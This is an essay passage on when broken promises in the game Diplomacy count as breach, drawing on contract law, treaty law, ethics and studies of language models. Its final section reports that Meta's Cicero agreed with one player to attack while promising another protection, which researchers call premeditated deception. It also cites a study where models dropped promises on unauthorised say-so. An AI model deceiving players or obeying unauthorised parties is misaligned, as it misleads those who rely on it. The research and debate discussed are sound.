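A chain does more than assign blame. In the original bargain, Italy had little to gain from leaving Tyrolia once it held Munich. Now it can lose the fall support by staying. Suppose that leaving costs Italy 2 points, Austria's support of Munich is worth 3, and *q* is the chance that Austria will give the support if it owes it. Leaving aside any loss of trust, Italy can expect:

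```
                      Italy leaves     Italy stays
Separate promises        3q - 2            3q
Chain                    3q - 2            0
```

With separate promises, Italy always does better by staying if Austria would keep its own promise regardless. Under the chain, Italy should leave if *q* is above two thirds.

Austria has nothing further to wait for in F1903M, so if it cares only about its gains from this deal, it will withhold the last support. Italy will expect this and stay in Tyrolia. Austria will expect that in turn, so it has no reason to help in F1902M. Adding a fourth or fifth instalment only moves the problem to a later phase. Game theorists meet the same problem when players repeat a game a known number of times, and the usual remedy is to leave the end uncertain. An open debt works similarly, because neither side knows which favour will be the last.

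*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with enforceable contracts. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, played four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In one condition, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In another, they could sign contracts that moved points between players depending on what each did.

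Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how such a contract works. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Now add a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points:

| Your choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
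| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so neither has to trust the other. In the experiments, each model proposed a contract, the models voted on the proposals, and they played under the winning one if they accepted it.

| Condition | Average score (0 = all defect, 1 = all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
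| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 |

Without repeated play, reputation, mediation or contracts, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Reputation worked worse than repeated play. The models scored 0.32 when they changed partners each round and could see their new partners' past behaviour, and only 0.23 when they could also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Cooperation then rose to between 90 and 100 per cent under repeated play, mediation and contracts.

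Unlike the deal over Munich, each of these contracts covers a single round in which everyone moves at once, with no dated instalments, and the game enforces the payments. Diplomacy has no points to transfer, so the closest thing to a payment for Italy's departure in the spring is Austria's support in the fall, which Austria can withhold even after Italy has left.

Language models don't always write good contracts either. In the public goods game, where several players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, 94 per cent of their proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent would have. The trust game is the closest to Austria's position in the fall of 1902, because one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the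 time in that game, and those of the other models only 50 to 67 per cent.

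## When does an unmet condition excuse a move that looks like betrayal?

In S1903M Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to hold, and Austria complains of betrayal. Italy had promised Austria, "If you support me into Munich, I'll leave Tyrolia next spring." The complaint is fair only if that promise was in force. A judge therefore has to go back to F1902M and check whether the condition was met and, if it wasn't, whether Italy caused the failure.

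| What happened in F1902M | Verdict on Italy for staying | Reason | Where judges may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria never ordered the support | No breach; the promise lapsed | The condition failed | Hardly anywhere |
| Austria ordered it and Russia cut it | Breach | Austria gave the order that Italy asked for | Some take "into Munich" to mean that Italy must arrive |
| Austria ordered it, but Italy never ordered the attack | Breach | Italy blocked its own condition | Italy may have kept the right to call off the attack |
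| Austria supported a different attack, which let Italy into Munich | Breach | Austria's army helped Italy as much as the promised order would have | Strict judges want the exact order |
| Austria announced that it would not help, and didn't | No breach; the promise lapsed | The condition failed, and Italy knew in advance | Austria's words may have been too vague for a refusal |

Most of the reasons come from the Restatement's rules on conditions, as reproduced in Open Casebook. Those rules can't bind players, but they cover very similar disputes.

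### Austria gave no support

If Austria's army holds in Silesia, Italy may stay in Tyrolia, even if Italy gets into Munich anyway because Berlin doesn't support Munich.

Austria's reason for holding doesn't matter either, even if it meant to help and missed the deadline. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a theatre manager hires an actress for six months and she dies in the first week. The manager owes nothing more under the contract, and he has no claim against her estate. English (2022) argues in an Oxford thesis that English law's rules on breach, on events that defeat a contract and on shared mistakes all free the parties because their duties depended on something that didn't happen or wasn't true, whether or not anyone is at fault.

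Austria has only declined an offer, unless it answered "Deal" and so made a joint contract. Likewise, the owner of the ship bound for Portsmouth loses his fee if he stops on the way, but he breaks a promise only if he had also promised to sail directly.

Italy can also waive its condition. A tenant may owe rent only if the landlord clears some property from the premises. If the tenant says he'll pay even though some of that property is still there, he owes the rent. Similarly, if Italy writes in the winter, "Never mind about Munich, I'll still go", it is bound to leave as it promised Austria.

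### Russia cut the support

Here Austria ordered the support, which is all the order test requires, so Italy is in breach if it stays. Burgess gives a general reason for judging Austria by its order: an agent can promise only its own behaviour, so Austria couldn't have promised what Russia would do.

A tender, or offer to perform, can also oblige the other side to perform before it has received anything. The comparison is imperfect because a seller who is offered the money could have accepted it, while Italy did nothing to lose Austria's support.

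The Restatement's rule for doubtful wording is a closer comparison. If one reading of a condition could leave someone unpaid for work already done, courts prefer another, unless that person controlled the event or took the risk. In one illustration, a main contractor agrees to pay a plumber five days after the building's owner pays the contractor. The owner becomes insolvent and never pays, but the contractor must still pay the plumber within a reasonable time. Austria is in the plumber's position because it has already used its army for Italy's benefit and had no control over Russia.

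In another illustration, with the opposite result, a mining company pays the owner of an untested process $5,000 in advance to help reopen a mine and promises $15,000 more once the mine is working. The process fails, and the owner gets nothing more because he took that risk. If Italy had written "if you get me into Munich" and had helped Austria somewhere else that fall as an advance on its promise, Austria would have taken a similar risk, and Italy could stay. A judge could reasonably read Italy's actual words that way, since Italy gained nothing from the support.

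The verdict changes if the messages show that Austria asked Russia to attack Silesia. Austria would then have arranged for its own support to fail, and it could hardly claim to have met the condition.

### Italy never attacked

If Austria orders the support but Italy's army in Bohemia holds, the support is void and the condition fails under the order test. If that were enough to excuse Italy, it could escape its promise by asking for help and then not using it.

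Under the prevention doctrine in contract law, a promisor can't rely on the failure of a condition if their own breach contributed materially to that failure (Restatement, section 245). A building owner who persuades the architect to withhold the certificate required for payment must still pay the builder. A house buyer whose purchase depends on a bank loan is liable to the seller if the buyer makes no reasonable effort to get one. In another example, a man agrees to pay his future wife $100,000 if she survives him. He later shoots her and himself, and dies a day after her. Her estate can claim the money.

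A court will treat the house buyer as having promised to try for the loan, even though he never said so explicitly. Similarly, Italy's request for support into Munich implies a promise to attack Munich, because the request makes little sense otherwise. Italy therefore has to order the attack or warn Austria in time for Austria to use its army elsewhere.

A player who forgot the order is in the same position as one who withheld it on purpose. In the California Court of Appeal's *Jacobs v. Tenneco West, Inc.* (1986), a company argued that it shouldn't have to prove anything about its board's approval until the other side showed that the company's officers had knowingly acted in bad faith. The court relied on section 245 to reject this argument. Under the comments to that section, the party that got in the way of a condition has the burden of proving that it would have failed anyway, rather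 than the other side having to prove that it would have been met.

Courts usually have to guess what would have happened if a party had acted differently. In Diplomacy, a researcher can replace Italy's hold with the attack and adjudicate the phase again. The other powers wrote their orders without seeing Italy's, so those orders can stay the same unless Italy had told someone its plans. Under the order test, Austria's support now matches Italy's attack, so Italy is in breach. Under the arrival test, the result depends on the other powers' orders. If Russia had attacked Silesia, the attack on Munich would have been two against two and would have bounced, so Italy may stay.

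Italy can stay free to decide whether to go for Munich by writing that choice into the promise. According to New York Courts' *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*, prevention applies only where it fits what the parties intended. If Italy had written "If I decide to go for Munich and you support me", Austria would have accepted the risk that its support would be void.

Some conduct that gets in the way is legitimate. In two illustrations, a seller has agreed to supply 3,000 tons of iron rails, and the buyer makes this harder by buying up rails from other sources. The seller is still liable for not delivering if the buyer needs those rails for his business, but not if the buyer only wants to stop the seller from performing. Under the arrival test, Italy might use its army in Tyrolia to support Venice, which leaves the attack on Munich too weak. This looks like ordinary defence if there is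 a French army in Piedmont, next to Venice, but like an excuse if nothing threatens Venice.

The support can also be void because Italy attacked with its other army. If Italy had said the army in Bohemia would attack, this is clearly prevention. If Italy never said which army would attack, judges may disagree over whether Italy should have said or Austria should have asked. Austria has the better case under the Restatement. A customer who orders plastic containers and delays choosing their colours is in breach, because the manufacturer can't go on without the choice. Similarly, only Italy could choose the army, so it should have told Austria.

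Finally, Italy may have called off the attack because it expected Austria to let it down. In another illustration, the owner of a concert hall lets it to someone else because an airline strike seems likely to keep a string quartet away. He is liable to the musicians if they charter a plane and arrive, but not if they couldn't have come. Italy takes the same risk when it acts on its guess. The Restatement recommends asking for an assurance first, but an assurance is worth less in Diplomacy because Austria can give one without meaning it.

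### A different attack that served Italy as well

For this case, add a Russian army in Prussia, which borders Berlin. Italy attacks Munich from Bohemia as planned. Austria uses its army in Silesia to support a Russian attack on Berlin, which Russia wouldn't have made alone. That attack dislodges the German army in Berlin and cuts its support of Munich, so Italy takes Munich by two against one. In the spring, Italy says Austria never supported it into Munich.

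Contract law has a strict answer and a lenient one. *Oppenheimer*, a New York case in Open Casebook, is an example of the strict one. Two companies agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" one of them delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work by a fixed date. On the last day, that company's lawyer telephoned to say the landlord had agreed, but the written consent came 23 days later. A jury awarded the company $1.2 million because it had substantially performed. New York's highest court overturned the award because parties must literally meet a condition they have clearly written down.

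In the older case of *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a builder put the wrong make of pipe into a house and the owner refused to pay the rest of the price. The builder won because his mistake was trivial and replacing the pipe would have meant tearing out much of the house. But the contract hadn't made the right pipe an express condition of payment.

Italy did say "if", which favours the strict answer, but the reasons for strictness are weaker here. The company in *Oppenheimer* had given the other side nothing and had no losses it could claim under the agreement, while Austria has used its army for a turn and Italy holds Munich. The Restatement allows a court to excuse even an express condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss and the condition wasn't a material part of the exchange. Players negotiating before a deadline also choose their words less carefully than lawyers drafting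 a lease.

On balance, Italy should leave Tyrolia, and the record should mark the breach as disputed. The case against Italy is stronger if Austria explained its plan beforehand and Italy raised no objection. That case fails if Italy had said why it needed that particular order, for instance because it couldn't rely on Russia. Austria's substitute order also has to be about as good as the original. If the Russian attack had never come, Austria's support for it would have been no use to Italy, and Italy's promise would have lapsed.

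### Austria said beforehand that it would not help

If Austria writes "I won't support you" and holds in Silesia, the promise lapses as it would have without the message. But the message lets Italy plan around the refusal. If Italy calls off the attack, nobody can accuse it of blocking the condition.

After a joint contract, such an announcement releases the other side, as it would have released England from its exchange with Germany. Lawyers call it a repudiation, and courts require it to be clear. A seller who says "I am not sure that I can perform" hasn't repudiated, and neither has one who tells only an outsider that they won't perform. So Italy isn't released if Austria says "I'm not sure I can spare the army", or if Italy is forwarded a message in which Austria tells Russia that it won't help. Italy is released if Austria tells it "I'll support you only if you leave Bohemia too", because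 Austria is refusing to perform on the agreed terms.

An act can also count as a refusal. The Restatement gives the example of a man who agrees to start work in ten days and, three days later, leaves on a voyage around the world. If Austria had promised in the spring to support the attack in the fall, and then moved its only suitable army out of reach of Munich, Italy could treat that as a refusal.

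Austria may also change its mind. In *Truman L. Flatt & Sons v. Schupf*, a company had agreed to buy land for $160,000 for an asphalt plant. When rezoning looked hopeless, it offered $142,500 instead. The sellers refused, and the company agreed to pay the full price. The sellers then claimed the contract was over. An Illinois appeals court held that asking for a lower price was not a clear refusal to perform, and that even if it had been, the company had withdrawn the refusal in time, because the sellers had neither acted on it nor said they considered the contract finished.

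The case is harder to judge when Austria refuses to give support but secretly orders it anyway. If Italy had already called off the attack, it owes nothing, because it relied on what Austria told it. If Italy attacked and took Munich with Austria's help, some judges would say that the refusal had ended the offer. The fairer verdict is that Italy still owes the departure, because it never relied on the refusal or withdrew the offer, and it learned of the support in time to leave in the spring.

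### What carries over to a game without courts

Courts use these rules to decide who must pay whom, and they can adjust the amount, for example by giving a builder his price minus the cost of a small defect. Diplomacy has no damages, so a judge can only say whether Italy was obliged to leave and, if it was, how serious the breach was.

The law's general duty of good faith doesn't carry over to Diplomacy either, since the official rules let players lie. The rule against prevention still applies, because Italy asked for the condition and so took on a duty not to block it. The distinction between a duty that never arose and one that Italy broke also still applies, as does the right to withhold performance. Open Casebook introduces its chapter by saying that self-help is usually "vastly cheaper than a lawsuit". In Diplomacy self-help is the only remedy, which makes mistakes serious. If Italy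 wrongly decides that it is free of its promise, Austria may retaliate, and Italy may see the retaliation as the first betrayal.

### When Austria releases Italy

If Austria gives its support but tells Italy in the winter that Italy may keep its army in Tyrolia, Italy can stay without breaking its promise, even though the condition was met. Only Austria or a power it has authorised can release Italy from the promise.

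The October 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, in which language models promised a colleague some task and often let the wrong person cancel it, ran to 1,440 scripted episodes. Most of its variations have a counterpart in Diplomacy:

| In the office | Over Tyrolia | What the promisor should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague cancels her request | Austria tells Italy that it may stay | The promise is over |
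| A person she named to decide cancels it | Austria lets Russia decide, and Russia tells Italy to stay | The promise is over |
| Another colleague or her manager cancels it | Germany tells Italy to stay | The promise still stands |
| Someone reports that she has cancelled it | Germany says that Austria no longer minds | Ask Austria |
| Someone claims that the task is impossible | Germany says that the army has nowhere to go | Check the map |
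| She cancels it, then someone else says to go ahead | Austria releases Italy, then Germany says that it must leave | The promise is still over |

The models handled hearsay badly. Without a rule about who could cancel a request, four of the six consulted the colleague in at most 10 per cent of runs after a second-hand report, and the other two did so in 32 and 44 per cent. When a bystander revived a request that the colleague had cancelled, five models acted on it in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8 per cent.

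Five models were also tested while keeping a written list of their promises. With the list alone, they carried out fewer cancelled promises (Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent), but in 42 to 85 per cent of runs they recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel. The list worked better with a policy on who could cancel. Accuracy for gpt-6-luna was 49 per cent with the policy alone and 83 per cent with both.

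If Italy stays because Germany said that Austria no longer minds, it is still in breach, though its honest mistake reduces the blame. A researcher shouldn't assume that Germany's message caused the breach, because three of the models in the study dropped their promises in 31 to 64 per cent of runs even when nobody had cancelled them. The study used scripted English office chats in which the other speakers were legitimate colleagues. Germany would gain from a quarrel between Italy and Austria, so its reports deserve more suspicion than theirs.

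### What a lapsed promise does not permit

If Austria withholds its support, Italy may stay in Tyrolia, but that alone doesn't permit Italy to attack Trieste. If the two powers had agreed in the spring to be at peace until one of them gave notice, that agreement still stands, and a move to Trieste breaks it.

Under the Restatement, also, a failure to perform releases the other side only from duties that belong to the same exchange, and duties under a separate contract continue. Italy can argue that the peace was part of the same exchange if it wrote, "Support me into Munich, and we'll have peace and I'll leave Tyrolia." Two agreements are more likely to be separate if they were made in different seasons and neither mentions the other.

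Austria's failure may still give Italy good reason to doubt the peace, especially if Austria had promised the support. Italy can then ask Austria what it intends, keep units at home, or tell Austria before the next orders are due that the peace is over.

### A decision procedure

A judge can take the questions in this order:

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the promisor withdraw the promise in time, or change its plans because of a clear refusal? | Nothing owed; go to 7 | Go to 2 |
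| 2 | Did the promisee, or someone it authorised, release the promisor? | Released; go to 7 | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Did the facts meet the condition, without the promisee arranging for its own help to fail? | In force; go to 6 | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Did the promisor block the condition or say that it no longer mattered? | In force, unless it blocked a condition that would have failed anyway; then go to 6, or to 7 if nothing is owed | Go to 5 |
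| 5 | Did the promisee give help of the kind that the condition was meant to secure, and about as good? | In force, but disputed; go to 6 | Lapsed; go to 7 |
| 6 | Did the promisor do what it owed when it was due? | Kept; go to 7 | Breach; go to 7 |
| 7 | Did the move break another promise to the same power? | Breach of that promise | No further breach |

In the first case, Austria orders its support for the attack from Bohemia. Italy has accepted a truce from Germany without telling Austria, so its army in Bohemia holds. Russia attacks Silesia. In the winter, Germany tells Italy that Austria no longer cares about Tyrolia, and Italy's army there holds in S1903M.

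Italy never withdrew its promise, and Austria never refused (step 1). Germany can't release Italy (step 2). The support was void, so the condition failed (step 3), but Italy caused that by not attacking. If the turn is adjudicated again with Italy attacking, the support order matches the attack, which satisfies the order test even though Russia cuts the support. The promise is therefore in force (step 4), and Italy broke it by holding (step 6). There is no other promise to check. If the bargain had used the arrival test, Italy would have owed nothing, because the attack bounces in the same adjudication.

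In the second case, Italy and Austria are also at peace until one of them gives notice. Austria says clearly that it won't support the attack on Munich, and it holds in Silesia. Italy attacks anyway and bounces. In S1903M, Italy orders its army from Tyrolia to Trieste without giving notice.

Italy didn't change its plans after the refusal (step 1), and there was no release (step 2). Austria gave no support (step 3), Italy did nothing to prevent that support (step 4), and Austria offered no substitute (step 5). The promise about Tyrolia lapsed, but the move to Trieste broke the peace (step 7). A checker that tested only whether Italy had left Tyrolia would record a kept promise, although Italy could have stayed without breaking a promise.

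## When do unstated conditions or changed circumstances excuse a broken promise?

Now suppose that the bargain over Munich has gone well for Italy. Austria ordered its support in F1902M, Italy took Munich, and the promise to leave Tyrolia is in force. In S1903M Italy's army stays in Tyrolia all the same. Italy might have any of these reasons, none of which its message mentioned:

| Italy's reason | Additions to the position |
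|---|---|
| Austria attacked Trieste | Italy has held Trieste since 1901, and in spring 1902 the two powers agreed to be at peace until one gives notice. In F1902M Austria supports the attack on Munich but also attacks the Italian army in Trieste, and bounces. |
| France threatens Venice | France has armies in Piedmont and Tuscany. Both border Venice, where Italy has one army. |
| Vienna is empty | Austria moved its army from Vienna to Galicia in F1902M and had no unit to build in the winter. |

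In the last case, Italy waits in Tyrolia so that it can enter Vienna in F1903M. A capture in the fall counts at once, so Austria would have no turn left in which to drive the army out. (If Italy had marched on Vienna in the spring, it would have kept the letter of its promise, which said only that the army would leave.)

### Three views of an unstated condition

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered promises whose effects have changed greatly by the time they fall due. He thought that probably everyone would expect the promisee to release the promisor. If the promisee refuses, some say that the promise binds in all cases, while others say that a considerable change removes the duty, perhaps because everyone understands promises to bind only while the material circumstances stay much the same. He complained that this principle "very much impairs the theoretical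 definiteness of the duty".

A middle position, which Liberman (2020) describes as widely accepted, is that promises create pro tanto obligations, which have real weight but can give way to something more important, such as a conflicting obligation. On this view, Italy is still bound by its promise when France threatens Venice, but may be justified in breaking it. The usual examples don't transfer well to Diplomacy, though, because someone who misses a promised lunch with a friend to save a drowning child has a duty to the child, while Italy merely wants to keep Venice.

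T. M. Scanlon's theory of promising also allows exceptions. Roughly, if Italy deliberately gives Austria an assurance that Austria wants, and Austria is confident that Italy will keep it, Italy must do as it said unless Austria consents to something else or Italy has a special justification. But Diplomacy players expect lies, and if Austria never believed Italy, Italy seems to owe it nothing under this principle, even though Italy asked for Austria's support and got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists expectation-based theories like Scanlon's alongside theories based on social conventions, joint commitments and "normative powers". Under a normative-power theory, people can bind themselves simply by promising. This suits a checker better, because it doesn't have to find out what Austria believed.

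The three views lead to different verdicts:

| Reason for staying | Promises carry tacit exceptions | Promises can be outweighed | Only stated conditions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria attacked Trieste | No breach | Justified breach | Breach |
| France threatens Venice | Breach, unless nobody could have expected the threat | Justified only if Italy stands to lose far more than Austria would gain | Breach |
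| Vienna is empty | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Italy is not to blame for the spring if there was no breach or if the breach was justified. If there was no breach, Italy owes nothing more, but after a justified breach Austria can still expect an explanation, and the army should leave once the danger has passed.

### When the law releases a promisor

Contract law allows some narrow unstated exceptions. *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)* quotes section 261 of the Restatement, which releases a party when an event makes performance impracticable. The event must not be that party's fault, and the contract must have rested on the assumption that it wouldn't happen. Many courts at first required performance to be impossible, but more recently they have accepted impracticability.

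A court could reach the same result by saying that every contract has an implied condition that nothing extraordinary will happen. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Common-Law Impracticability* (2016) calls this "bootstrap logic", because the court would be finding a condition it had put there itself. Under the Restatement, courts ask what the parties took for granted.

Keeping a promise in Diplomacy is rarely impracticable, because a player can always order an army to leave, and an order that bounces still keeps the promise. The law firm Quarles observes in its *Supply Chain Survival Series* that price increases alone don't make a contract impossible to perform. Likewise, the French threat to Venice makes leaving Tyrolia riskier for Italy, but not impossible.

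Section 265 covers frustration of purpose, where a party could still perform but would get almost nothing of value in return. Suppose Austria promises to support Munich in F1903M, and Italy promises to support an Austrian army in Serbia against Turkey in the same phase. By then, Turkey has lost every unit that could reach Serbia. Austria could still support Munich, but Italy's support in Serbia would now be worthless. Italy can't make this argument about Tyrolia, because it has already received Austria's support and taken Munich.

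The law firm Seyfarth recommends section 269 to parties who want to pause a contract rather than end it. Under that section, a temporary obstacle only suspends the duty. If France threatened Venice only in the spring, Italy would still have to keep its promise to leave in the fall.

States can also withdraw from treaties when circumstances change, but only within strict limits. Under Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the obligations that remain. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty or another obligation to the other party. The Energy Charter's note *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT)* adds that states may invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances.

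Under Article 44, a state must normally withdraw from the whole treaty, not just the clauses it dislikes. Italy wants to keep Munich and cancel only its own half of the bargain, which is one reason to be suspicious of its excuses.

These rules suggest four tests for an unstated excuse:

| Test | Austria attacked Trieste | France threatens Venice | Vienna is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Italy have foreseen the event when it promised? | It could reasonably rely on the peace | Yes, any neighbour may attack | Yes, Austria needs fewer guards if Italy is leaving |
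| Did Italy cause it? | No | No, unless it moved its defenders elsewhere | Partly, through the promise itself |
| Did it defeat the purpose or the basis of the deal? | Yes, the deal assumed peace | No | No |
| Could Italy have given notice before S1903M? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but that would have spoiled the surprise |
| Verdict if Italy stays | No breach | Breach, with less blame if Italy gave notice | Breach |

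### Austria attacked Trieste

Austria has broken the peace, so Italy may treat the peace as over. Whether Italy may also stay in Tyrolia is less clear. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets one party end a two-party treaty after the other commits a material breach of that same treaty, and the Restatement's rule for contracts is similar. But the Munich bargain was a separate agreement from the peace, and Austria gave the support it was asked for.

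Italy does better to argue that its promise had an unstated condition. If Italy had said during the talks, "I'll leave next spring unless you attack me first", Austria could hardly have objected without revealing its plans. If Italy had said "unless France threatens me", Austria would probably have asked how serious the threat had to be. If Italy had said "unless you leave Vienna empty", there would have been no deal. Both sides would have accepted only the first of these exceptions without discussion.

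A promise of this kind can therefore have a default exception for an attack by the promisee. Albert's rule that an act of war ends every agreement with the attacker is broader than the Munich bargain requires, but it is easy to check.

The attack excuses Italy only if it comes before Italy writes its orders. If Austria first attacks Trieste in S1903M, Italy can't have stayed in Tyrolia because of that attack. Italy can also lose the excuse by what it says afterwards. Under Article 45, a state can't invoke a breach or a change of circumstances if it learned the facts and then agreed that the treaty remained in force. Likewise, if Italy sees the attack and then tells Austria, "I'm annoyed about Trieste, but I'll still leave Tyrolia," it should leave.

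### France threatens Venice

Whether this excuse is plausible depends on where the armies are. Italy already has an army in Venice, which the two French armies can attack with a strength of two. Support from the army in Tyrolia would save it. If Venice were empty, Italy could defend it and keep the promise by moving the army there from Tyrolia.

Italy could try moving from Tyrolia to Piedmont instead. This saves Venice if France attacks from Tuscany with support from Piedmont, because the move cuts that support, but Italy loses Venice if France attacks from Piedmont with support from Tuscany. The promise therefore conflicts with the safest defence.

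Italy has still broken its promise. Attacks by neighbours are an ordinary risk in Diplomacy, and Austria has already done its part. Italy could have added "unless I need the army against France" to its offer, and Austria could then have decided whether to accept. Italy is less to blame because it stayed for defence, and an annotator can record that reason.

In extreme cases, a player may break a promise without blame. Sidgwick thought that many conscientious people would prefer to break a promise when keeping it required a sacrifice out of all proportion to the gain. If losing Venice would eliminate Italy, while Austria faced no danger from the army in Tyrolia, Italy would be justified in breaking its promise to Austria. The promise would still be broken, because Austria never agreed to an exception for Italy's survival.

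Sidgwick says that a promise also doesn't bind if both sides understood it to depend on a statement that turns out to be false. Suppose Austria tells Italy that France has agreed to leave Venice alone, and Italy replies, "Since France is out of the way, I'll leave Tyrolia." Italy's reply states the condition, even without an "if". If Italy had promised to leave Tyrolia without mentioning France, it would have a weaker excuse for staying. The treaty rule on mistakes, Article 48, doesn't help a state that had reason to suspect an error, and a Diplomacy player always has reason to suspect a rival's report.

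### Vienna is empty

Here Italy stays because it has found a better use for its army. Austria may have moved its own army to Galicia because Italy had promised to leave, in which case Italy would be exploiting the trust its promise created.

People judge a promise broken for gain more harshly than one broken out of fear. In *Breach Is for Suckers*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010) discuss an earlier experiment in which participants were more punitive toward people who broke a contract to make a gain than toward people who broke one to avoid a loss. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman suggest that people often see a breach as exploitation and a failure to return what the other side has given.

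*Unbundling Efficient Breach* illustrates the difference with a restaurant that cancels a private booking. In one version, it cancels because replacing the chef at short notice would cost too much. In the other, another group has offered more money for the same date. The customer loses the booking either way, but might accept less compensation in the first version. Italy is in the first restaurant's position if it breaks a promise because it needs to defend Venice, and in the second's if it does so to take Vienna.

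Italy's orders can help distinguish defence from opportunism. Supporting Venice in S1903M suggests defence, while holding in Tyrolia and then attacking Vienna in the fall suggests opportunism. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Italy could have stayed in Tyrolia out of fear and noticed only later that Vienna was empty.

Other experiments measure how often people keep promises when their circumstances don't change. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) tested 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one experiment, participants received 4 euros, and 63 per cent kept a promise to pay back at least half. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22 per cent did so. In the other experiment, 54 per cent kept a promise to stamp a postcard and post it within a week.

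The participants could break these promises without any foreseeable penalty, so the results suggest that many people feel bound by their word. The results don't show how many would have kept their promises if something had gone wrong in the meantime. One participant quoted in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* said that agreements should bind whatever the circumstances, "with very rare exceptions indeed".

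### Why "unless things change" can't be checked

Suppose an annotator decides to add a general exception to Italy's promise:

```
C(Italy, Austria,
  Austria supports the attack on Munich and nothing important changes,
  Italy's army leaves Tyrolia in S1903M)
```

Something important always changes in Diplomacy. In this game, Munich has a new owner, as Italy wanted. If that change excused Italy, its own success in the bargain would give it a reason not to complete the deal. If Italy can decide afterward which changes are important, no set of orders would prove a breach, and its promise to leave would depend only on whether it still wanted to.

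The effect on statistics is large. Take the earlier invented set of 40 promises that came into force, of which the promisors kept 30 and broke 10. Suppose that 2 of the 10 breaches have an excuse that passes the tests, so that nothing was owed in those cases:

| Rule for unstated exceptions | Kept | Broken | Nothing owed | Share kept, where something was owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 0 | 75% |
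| Only those that pass the tests | 30 | 8 | 2 | 79% |
| Any change that the promisor names | 30 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

With the last rule, every player who can think of an excuse has a perfect record.

Annotators should therefore agree on a short list of exceptions before they look at the orders. For the promise about Tyrolia, the list could contain an Austrian attack on Italy before the orders for S1903M are due and the loss of the army that was supposed to leave. Any other exception counts only if it appears in the messages. Sidgwick held that a promise binds to the extent that both sides understand it the same way, and by the same reasoning an exception that only Italy had in mind isn't part of the promise.

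A short list will sometimes give a harsh result, but a field for the reason can record that Italy was defending Venice. An automated judge can do something similar with an "under pressure" label. The reason should stay separate from the verdict, so that another researcher can disagree with the excuse without having to decide again whether Italy left.

### What notice does

Under Article 65 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that wants to leave a treaty because of changed circumstances must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally allow at least three months for objections. Diplomacy players have less time, but Italy can still give notice and explain its reasons in the talks before S1903M.

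Notice doesn't cancel a promise already in force, but it gives Austria time to protect Vienna and may lead to a better solution. If Austria has an army in Trieste (as it may in the case about France), that army could support the Italian army in Venice, freeing the army in Tyrolia to leave. Austria could also agree to wait until the fall, and Italy could then stay for the spring without breaking its promise.

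Italy's silence is some evidence that it wanted to take Vienna rather than just defend Venice. If Italy only wants to defend Venice, it loses little by telling Austria, although it may worry that Austria will tell France. If it wants to take Vienna, a warning would ruin the plan. A judge should give less weight to silence when Italy had little time to warn Austria, for example if it learned of the French attack from a message minutes before the deadline.

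A player can also use a valid excuse without having given notice. Article 65 lets a state that gave no notice still raise its reasons when another party complains. If Austria attacked Trieste, Italy may stay in Tyrolia without a warning, because Austria already knows about the attack.

### Cicero's changes of mind

Meta's program Cicero has been central to a dispute about the difference between lying and changing one's mind. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that they had made it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally but sometimes changed its mind, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

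The developers repeated this when they answered questions online. In *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*, MetaAI_Official said that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed but never lied to mislead an opponent. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the program, added that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the attack before it offered to protect England. A later change of mind therefore can't explain it.

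The developers' account is still technically possible, because Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message and could have switched from attack to defence and back again. *We need to talk about Cicero* grants this but considers it an absurd way to think about deception. It compares the case to two people who have agreed to share a flat, one of whom then gets an unexpected job offer in another town. She has changed her mind in an acceptable way if she tells the other at once, but not if she says nothing for weeks.

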